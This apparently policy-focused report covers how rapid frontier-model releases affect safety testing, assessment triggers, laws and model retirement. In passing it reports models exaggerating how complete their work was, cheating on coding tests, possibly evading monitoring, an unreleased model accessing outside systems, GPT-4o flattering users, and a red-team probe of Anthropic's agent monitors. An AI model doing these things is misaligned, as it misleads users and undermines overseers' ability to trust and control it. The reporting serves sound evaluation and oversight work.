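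However, automated tests become less useful as models improve. By September 2026, Anthropic's models had passed the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research skill, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied most on its staff's experience using the model in their daily work, where Mythos 5.1 still stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. More computing power cannot compress several weeks of such experience into a day.

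Anthropic said its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5 because its staff had used the newer model less. The company did not think this changed its overall confidence much, since several other arguments supported the same conclusions. But if the time between finishing a model and releasing it keeps shrinking, evidence from staff use will weaken for every version, while the automated tests that might replace it become easier for models to pass or recognise.

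### More access in the same number of days

Outside evaluators now get more than chat access to the models they test. In February 2025, METR had a week to test an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. For Mythos 5.1, it could read the model's reasoning, and Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who studies the automation of AI research. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. Visible reasoning saves time because it can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable or unwilling to do a task.

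Deeper access can let an evaluator say more after two weeks, but much of the information comes from the lab, and the evaluator has to take it partly on trust. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew of earlier models, with its own tests as a supplement. It did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's reports on its models. METR said these reviews had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

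Labs can also make more time for testing by starting earlier. OpenAI gave outside evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5, which helped METR begin four weeks before the release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before the company could use it internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm inside a lab before any customer sees it. Testers can also discover a serious problem while there is still time to retrain the model.

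METR thinks that some questions can't be answered within a testing window. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote that a future model might seem better behaved only because it had learned to evade monitoring, and that a traditional test before release could not rule this out. Checking would require deep access to the lab's internal systems. METR came closer to that access when it worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks to study the company's research pace. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 during those weeks. A study on that scale can follow changes across several versions, but each new model still needs its own check for faults such as the one that stopped the UK institute from testing GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

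## Which new versions get a full safety assessment

A full assessment can take weeks of specialists' time, and OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new flagship about every eight weeks. Neither company can repeat every test on every version, so each needs a rule for when a version differs enough from earlier ones to need another full assessment. The rule has to specify how to measure the difference and which earlier model to compare with.

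### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, was unusually exact about which models needed a comprehensive assessment. A model needed one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, meaning that its effective compute had risen at least fourfold or that six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

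Effective compute measures an improvement by the extra training compute that would have produced it. Suppose Heron 3.1 takes no more compute to train than Heron 3, but better methods make it perform as well as a Heron 3 trained with 1.5 times the compute. Its effective compute is 1.5 times Heron 3's. Anthropic called the concept fairly new, and it added the six-month limit because it had no good way to measure what fine-tuning contributed.

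The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of the policy that, in the first year, it finished one round of evaluations three days late. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

The pace of progress determines which trigger comes first. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold annual rise in effective compute as its example of normal progress, with a threefold gain from more computing multiplied by a threefold gain from better methods. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If two years of progress happened in one, effective compute would rise 81-fold a year and a fourfold rise would take less than four months.

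Claude Opus 4.1 came out 75 days after Opus 4 and met neither condition, according to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025). Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but left out trials with human participants, expert red-teaming and new tests by government partners. *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, by thezvi, pointed out that the rule made the whole testing process optional.

The results mostly supported Anthropic's decision. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4, and did slightly worse on several AI research tasks. In simulated conversations, it cooperated with serious misuse about 25 per cent less often. However, on coding problems that tend to elicit cheating, a monitoring program flagged cheating in 12 per cent of Opus 4.1's attempts, up from 9 per cent for Opus 4.

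The new tests also exposed an error in the full assessment of Opus 4. Anthropic had reported in May that Opus 4 cheated on 5 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19 per cent. A lab that skips tests on small updates is less likely to find such errors.

### When small steps add up

Suppose each new version of Heron has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, and only Heron 3 has had a full assessment.

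| Version | Relative to the previous release | Relative to Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Heron 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Heron 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Heron 3.4 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

If the lab compares each version with the previous release, no version ever reaches the fourfold threshold, however many it makes. If it compares them with Heron 3, then Heron 3.4 needs a full assessment. In general, when each step multiplies effective compute by r and the threshold is K, the lab reaches the threshold after

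n = ln K / ln r

steps, rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 3.4, so four steps.

Anthropic's old rule rightly compared each new model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Opus 4.1 had only lighter tests, so Opus 4 remained the baseline. If those tests had counted, each small update could have become the baseline for the next, without the lab ever reaching the threshold for another comprehensive assessment.

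The time limit is a useful backstop because effective compute is hard to measure. If Heron versions come out 58 days apart, the six-month limit is reached between Heron 3.3 and Heron 3.4, so Heron 3.4 needs a full assessment even if the lab has underestimated the increase in effective compute at every step. Heron 3.3 still goes on sale without one, with 3.4 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model. A threshold limits how much a model can change without a full assessment, but it always allows some change.

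### The best assessed model as the yardstick

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July replaced the fourfold trigger with the company's own judgement. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of a new public model if it decides the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

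Anthropic reasoned similarly about two Opus models in 2026. In May, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. In July, it judged Opus 5 "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. Opus 5 therefore did not count as an advance, despite its new whole version number and a higher ECI score than Opus 4.8. Anthropic still tested both models and published system cards for them.

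Comparing a new model with the company's best makes sense for dangers that depend on the most capable system in existence. It works less well for misuse, which also depends on who can use the model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while anyone could buy Opus 4.8. If its safeguards fail, a weaker model on general sale can help more criminals than a stronger one that few people can use.

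The new rule can also bring back the problem of small steps. An analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, so each new version can become part of the baseline for the next, and a series of modest improvements might never require a separate analysis. Anthropic relies on regular reports about all its models to catch the accumulated change.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so the public could not read o3's safety results either when GPT-4.1 launched.

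Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were voluntary but the industry's main way of disclosing safety tests. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important.

OpenAI's argument was reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities, since a model weaker than o3 was unlikely to exceed o3's. But a weaker model can still behave worse, and a comparison of overall intelligence would not reveal that. Later in April, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code.

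The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release, as well as incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An internal group of OpenAI leaders decides unclear cases. In the accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". If OpenAI still judged that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, neither text would clearly require a system card for it.

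The rule for updates is partly circular. OpenAI can't discover an unexpected jump in capability without testing the model, but the framework requires tests only for models it covers. OpenAI partly addressed this in May 2026 with a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under it, OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report, but it doesn't have to.

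The 2025 framework was OpenAI's response to faster releases. OpenAI wrote that it needed automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still worked. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test.

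Google DeepMind has also dropped its numerical targets for how often to test models. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed to test them after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Later versions use more general wording.

Vague wording is common in these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken a rule that leaves the decision to its own judgement. The scores measure written promises, so a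 company could do better or worse in practice, and they predate the 2026 changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Laws that leave the threshold to the lab

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but these large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as one.

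A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A lab with a loose definition of "substantially modified" could comply with the law while publishing few new reports.

SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because all training counts toward the total, a lab can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into small updates. But by Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-4.5 is above the threshold and the more capable GPT-5 is below it, though OpenAI may treat GPT-5 as covered anyway.

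OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how much compute they used to train GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.1, which both came out before SB 53 took effect. If similar models were released today, the law might not cover them. Even if it covered a model like Opus 4.1, Anthropic could argue that an incremental improvement on Opus 4 was not a substantial modification.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's approach.

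The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The Act's duties for such models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code of practice.

According to OpenAI, the code requires the company to update its report on a released model if it has good reason to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example because further post-training has changed what the model can do. Every six months, OpenAI must also consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer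 under the code's criteria.

The six-month check matters less when releases are frequent. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced each flagship within 98 days, so none was its best model for six months. Under the code, reports on new models therefore matter more than updates to old ones. The rule about material changes is still important for models that change without a new name, such as those behind an alias.

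### METR's safe margin

METR estimates how capable a model would have to be to cause a particular kind of catastrophe and how long normal progress would take to reach that level, rather than asking how much a model has changed. A later model that is progressing as expected and is still well below the danger level needs only a shorter check, like the one METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after its longer study of GPT-5. The two dangers METR considered were AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and AI that obtains its own resources and evades shutdown.

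In assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered a 20-hour time horizon too short for either danger. It reasoned that people would need more than a tenth of the original coding time to review and correct an AI's work, so a tenfold speedup would require almost complete automation. A model with a 20-hour horizon would fail about half the time at well-defined tasks of that length, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. AI agents also tend to do worse in ordinary work than on tidy test problems.

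If the time horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from H₀ to a limit H is

d × log₂(H / H₀)

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, so the horizon would have to double 2.9 times to reach 20 hours. That would take about 12 months if it doubles every four months, or 20 months if it doubles every seven. METR had found both rates in past data, depending on the period.

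METR then made a more pessimistic forecast. It resampled its data many times to find a range of plausible starting points and growth rates, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. It took the value that only 2.5 per cent of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

GPT-5.5 came out that month with a time horizon of about seven and a half hours, according to Epoch AI's rough conversion from ECI scores. That fits METR's forecast.

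The method would most obviously fail if progress suddenly sped up. If progress doubled in speed, the 12 months would shrink to six. This is a realistic possibility, because METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. METR warned that an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend, and that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

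The tests may also stop giving reliable measurements before a model reaches the limit. To see how long a horizon its tasks could measure, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task into one hypothetical model. That model had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with some flawed tasks excluded, so METR had not shown that it could measure a horizon of 20 hours. By June 2026 it could no longer get a robust measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

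METR also relied on OpenAI's statements that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and that the model's abilities matched the growth in training compute. The method covered only the two dangers METR had chosen, not biological weapons or other misuse, where a model could improve sharply while its time horizon stayed on trend.

A lab can also match the depth of outside testing to the size of the change in a model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that after a minor update, evaluators might only need to question the model and read its answers. Evaluators would get a partial view of its internal workings after a significant jump in capability, and full access after a step change. This uses scarce experts more efficiently, but someone first has to judge how large the change is.

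### Reviewing the company instead of each release

Some risks can change without a new version, for example if a lab gives its AI agents access to more of its computers or starts relying on them to check each other's work. Tests of a single model before release would miss both changes, so since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has required a regular report on the risks of all its public models and some of its internal ones.

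Anthropic publishes these Risk Reports every three to six months, separately from the system cards that accompany new models. Each report also reviews changes to the company's safeguards and decisions it has made since the last report, such as starting to use a powerful model internally. The reports can show the combined effect of several small steps, and they are due even if no single model triggers a new assessment.

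A report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could go about seven months without being covered. Between the February and August 2026 reports, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5. To cover these gaps, Anthropic is meant to analyse a significantly more capable model separately, but it decides which models qualify. Once it decides that an internal model with significantly greater risks qualifies, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

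*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the reports but warns that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The policy requires an outside review if a report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, which makes such a review more likely. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also require a review of any report, which may be public or private. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, by which time customers may already be using the models.

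METR has begun to study companies as well as individual models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader exercises in 2026. One, in February and March, led to METR's Frontier Risk Report in May, and the other was its study of Anthropic's research pace from August to October. The same page lists nine evaluations of individual models or groups of models in 2025 but only two in 2026, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The list leaves out some work, such as tests of Mythos 5.1, but METR has clearly not increased the number of its model reports to match the pace of releases.

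METR now wants to examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI speeds up the developer's research. This requires evidence from inside the company.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside labs continuously, with access similar to an employee's, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already have on-site inspections. The lab could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that merely make it look bad.

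Two early trials suggest what this could achieve. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its models' break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. Evaluators who already had an agreement could have started sooner and might have seen more.

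Amodei and Altman have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues also point to Illinois's SB 315 (2026), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit checks whether a company complies with the law, so a lab could pass by correctly following a weak rule.

Evaluators who work inside a lab all year could notice a problem within days, but the public might wait up to three months for their report. OpenAI or Anthropic can release one or two flagship models in that time. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how labs monitor, restrict and align the AI they use themselves. An evaluator with that focus might never test whether a new version gives customers more help with a biological weapon, so labs still need to run those tests before each release.

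## What fast replacement means for users and developers

On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will stop accepting developers' requests for GPT-5, 491 days after it released the model. Any program that still calls GPT-5 by name will fail that day. OpenAI has released eight flagships since GPT-5 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model, as the replacement. But a program that worked with GPT-5 may not work properly with a better model, so its developers have to check before they switch.

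### How a model leaves service

Developers can request either a dated snapshot of a model or an alias for the latest version, which the lab can point to a different snapshot overnight. Google pointed its alias for the latest Flash model to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. OpenAI moved its chat-latest alias to another snapshot on 24 November, but it recommends the GPT-6.2 models for software that customers depend on.

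A lab usually withdraws a model in two steps. It first deprecates the model, which means it announces a retirement date and suggests a replacement while the old model keeps working. On the retirement date, requests for the old model either fail or go to a different model.

OpenAI and Anthropic let requests for retired models fail, while xAI and Google now often redirect them to another model. When xAI retired eight models on 15 May 2026, it sent requests for six of them to Grok 4.3 and charged Grok 4.3's prices. xAI's *Migration Guides* said developers did not need to change their code, but advised them to choose a replacement themselves to avoid unexpected costs.

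A redirect suits a small app that nobody maintains any more, because it keeps the app running. For the accounting firm, an error may be safer. Its developers would notice within minutes if every invoice failed, but it could take them weeks to notice that a new model was misreading one invoice in 50.

Even a redirect between similar models can raise a customer's bill. From 15 December 2026, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon costs the same per token but can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, so the same request may cost more and take longer, according to Google's notice in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

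Labs retire models mainly to free computing capacity. Even a rarely used model occupies the memory of a group of chips, which then can't serve a popular model. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. OpenAI instead cited reliability and a simpler choice of models in its email to developers about its 2026 shutdowns (copied in the forum post *Deprecation notice*).

### Notice periods and time in service

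OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as its coding models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. Previews may get only two weeks, so the company advises against using them for critical work. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model. It also gives the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, normally a year after release.

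Google's rules are looser. Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new customers from using the model a month before it retires. In the separate Gemini API, Google emails developers two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias. In July 2026 it clarified that this applies only to breaking changes, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation. xAI's guide lists retirement dates for particular models but no minimum notice period.

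The table compares these rules with what the labs did. It measures the time from the day developers could first use a finished model (or a preview, where marked) to the day the lab withdrew or redirected it, or plans to.

| Model | In service | Days | Days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 – 14 Jan 2027 | 640 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 – 11 Dec 2026 | 491 | 183 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 – 1 Apr 2027 | 504 | 182 |
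| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 – 15 Jun 2026 | 389 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 – 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 – 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 – 22 Jan 2027 | 424 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 – 1 Dec 2026 | 532 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 – 9 Mar 2026 | 111 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May – 8 Oct 2026 | 142 | 0 |
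| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug – 8 Oct 2026 | 56 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct – 15 Dec 2026 | 63 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 – 15 May 2026 | 310 | about 9 |

A lab can release models often and still keep each one available for a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic kept each of their models in the table available for at least a year. A developer who adopted GPT-5 on its first day could skip the next seven or eight flagships, but would then have to make one large change instead of several small ones.

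Google gave developers much less choice in 2026. It had offered Gemini 3.7 Flash at an introductory price meant to last until 31 December, but on 8 October it announced the model's deprecation and sent all requests to 3.8 Flash the same day. Developers who preferred 3.7 for its lower token use could stay on it for only 36 days after 3.8 came out. An older version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined deprecation as an announcement of a future shutdown, but the term no longer guarantees any time to prepare.

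Gemini 3 Pro was a preview, but it was also Google's best model. ModelsLab, which sells access to AI models, complained that Google gave 11 days' notice before withdrawing the model, although Google's documentation called for at least two weeks. Developers had to move to a model that was less than three weeks old.

OpenAI has also fallen short of its own standard of six months' notice. It gave three months' notice that GPT-4.1 and two GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 October 2026, and its deprecations page lists no safety or compliance reason. Anthropic has kept its promise on notice but now gives less than it used to. It gave about six months for the model retirements it announced in January and June 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every one announced since December 2025.

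Many customers reach a model through another company, which may withdraw it earlier or later than the lab does. GitHub, which offers a choice of models in its coding assistant Copilot, dropped GPT-4.1 on 1 June 2026, more than seven months before OpenAI's own date. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave 25 days' notice. Oracle kept Grok 4 on its cloud until 15 August, three months after xAI withdrew it, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*.

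### Why a better model can break working software

Replacing a model can also break programs that use it. Many programs set a number called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Anthropic's newer models reject any request that changes it from the default, so a program that set a low temperature for Opus 4.6 would get an error from Opus 4.7. Google's redirect from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash also removes the temperature setting and changes how developers set the amount of reasoning. Google lists these as breaking changes, so some redirected requests may need new code.

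These errors are at least easy to see. It is harder to notice a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which researchers call a negative flip. Suppose the accounting firm tests 1,000 invoices on Heron 3 and Heron 3.1:

| | Heron 3.1 right | Heron 3.1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 3 right | 810 | 40 |
| Heron 3 wrong | 90 | 60 |

Accuracy rises from 85 to 90 per cent, because Heron 3.1 fixes 90 invoices and breaks only 40. Still, 4 per cent of all invoices get worse. In general,

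new accuracy − old accuracy = f − n

where f is the share of cases fixed and n is the share of negative flips. A launch table gives only the left-hand side. With accuracies of 85 and 90 per cent, n could be anything from zero to 10 per cent.

Negative flips affect more jobs when a program uses a model several times in a row. If a job has five steps, each as reliable as the invoice test, and errors are independent, the new model raises the chance that the whole job succeeds from 44 per cent (0.85⁵) to 59 per cent (0.9⁵). But a step that used to work now fails in 40 of 850 cases, so about 21 per cent of the jobs that used to succeed will fail.

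New failures also tend to do more harm than old ones. People know which kinds of invoices Heron 3 gets wrong and check those by hand, but they have probably stopped checking the kinds it always got right.

In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained why the company was not yet retiring o3-mini, an older reasoning model. He said it was impossible to prevent regressions for every use, especially with prompts that developers had tuned to the old model's quirks, and that OpenAI generally did not want to make developers "swap models every few months" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

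The clearest published measurement of how a model's behaviour changes between versions predates the recent speed-up. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 per cent in the March version to 10 per cent in the June version. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but cause an error when a program runs the text. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one.

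Most public evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists of averages, which can show a decline but not how many tasks went from working to failing. For example, cheating rose from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, and Grok 4.3 Beta had a lower ECI score, but neither result shows how many customers' tasks stopped working. Most new versions had higher averages, and their published scores don't show whether anything got worse.

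### The cost of switching safely

The simplest protection is to pin a snapshot, which lets the developer decide when to change models, but only until the snapshot is retired. Delaying the change also costs money. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. If that rate held over GPT-5's 491-day life, a customer who stayed to the end at the original price would by then be paying about 22 times the going rate for the same ability.

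A pinned snapshot can also get worse without any change to its weights. In August 2025 Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version of the service, which lowered the quality of the answers. Anthropic said the fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Regression tests catch more. The developers keep a set of real cases with known answers, run the old and new models on it, and check every case where the results differ. The set has to be fairly large. With 100 invoices, the accounting firm should expect about nine fixes and four new failures. That gives the new model a lead of five, which could easily be due to chance because the standard error of the difference is about √(9 + 4) = 3.6 cases. With all 1,000 invoices, the lead is 50 and the standard error is about 11,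 which leaves little doubt that Heron 3.1 is better overall.

The developers also need to run each case several times, since a result that changes in one run may not be a true flip. Then someone has to judge whether the 40 failures matter more than the 90 fixes. At the 2026 pace, a team that did this for each new flagship from OpenAI and Anthropic would do it about 13 times a year. Developers may also have to replace their testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

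In a staged switch, the developers send a small share of real work to the new model first. If the firm handles 2,000 invoices a day and sends 5 per cent of them to Heron 3.1, the new model will get about four invoices a day wrong that the old model would have got right (negative flips). The other 1,900 stay on the old model. A staged switch finds problems that the test set missed, but both models must be available while it runs. Six months is ample and 60 days is workable. With a same-day redirect, the only overlap is the weeks between the new model's release and the redirect.

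Customers who fine-tuned a model have the most to lose. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions, so customers have to repeat the training on a newer model. From 6 January 2027, even active fine-tuning customers will no longer be able to start fine-tuning on OpenAI's self-service platform. In some cases, developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by reserving dedicated computing capacity through OpenAI's sales team.

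### Research on models that are gone

Researchers can no longer check published results about Claude Opus 4.1 by repeating the experiments through Anthropic's API. Anthropic lists the loss of models for ongoing and comparative studies as a drawback of retiring them. Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, so if a team spent six months on experiments and writing, peer reviewers had at most six months to ask for another run.

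Retiring models also limits comparisons over time. Researchers can't run a new benchmark on commercial models that labs have already withdrawn, so they can compare old and new models only by using older tests that were run on both.

Redirects are a worse risk for research because the experiment still appears to work. Since 1 December 2026, a script that requests Gemini 2.5 Pro has been getting answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unless researchers check which model replied, they could publish results under the wrong model's name or mix two models in one data set. Using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and keep, avoids the problem, but researchers can't use it to study how ChatGPT or Claude behaved in 2025.

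### GPT-4o

People who talk to a model have no test set, and they may value things that no benchmark measures. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in 2024, and OpenAI changed it several times under the same name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model praise poor ideas and agree with almost anything users wrote. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. OpenAI could move users off this version within days because it still had the earlier one.

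On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that users got no transition period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, so their software was protected from the sudden change.

OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing list of models. Many users had never switched from the default model and so had missed a year of improvements. But on Reddit, users complained that GPT-5 was worse for creative writing, role-play and emotional nuance, and some said the change affected their work. The day after GPT-5's launch, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. It was back in their menu by 12 August, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

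The protest had a precedent less than two weeks before GPT-5's launch, when people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired in July. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that labs should now expect such reactions, though the mourners had been easy to dismiss as eccentrics.

Some critics thought the attachment was a reason to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre argued that its training made it prone to flatter users and reinforce delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. Willison relayed a more cautious view from Casey Fiesler, a professor who comments on technology ethics. She agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful, but noted that people who already relied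 on it for advice could be hurt by losing it without warning.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. That gave users 15 days' notice, far less than developers normally get. OpenAI (2026) explained that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had more personality and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

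The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates users' attachment to GPT-4o. Only paying customers could choose the model after August 2025, so if OpenAI counted all users, most of them had no access to it. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025 would be about 700,000 people. OpenAI could still reasonably decide not to reserve chips for a model that so few customers used, but the short notice is harder to justify because the company had known since August how strongly some of them felt about the model.

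Advance notice of a model's retirement doesn't solve every problem for users. In a 2026 forum post titled *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a GPT-5.1 user made a similar complaint and asked OpenAI to add new abilities while keeping the assistant's behaviour. Labs can offer settings for tone, but a "friendly" setting doesn't make a new model the same as the old one. Developers can use the last GPT-4o snapshots until 14 January 2027.

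### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has set no date. Storing weights costs little because it needs only disk space, whereas serving a model needs chips. Users who miss Claude 3 Sonnet can't use it now, but Anthropic could restore it later.

Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and keeps the transcripts. It takes seriously the possibility that models have interests, and it lists risks to safety and model welfare among the drawbacks of retirement. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6 (the second 3.5 Sonnet), the model's answers were generally neutral and included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial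 support page for people moving between models.

A model's answers in such an interview depend on its training and on how people phrase the questions, so they are weak evidence of what it wants, if it wants anything. The support page is useful even if the interviews are not, because users' attachment is real. None of these measures extends the 60-day notice.

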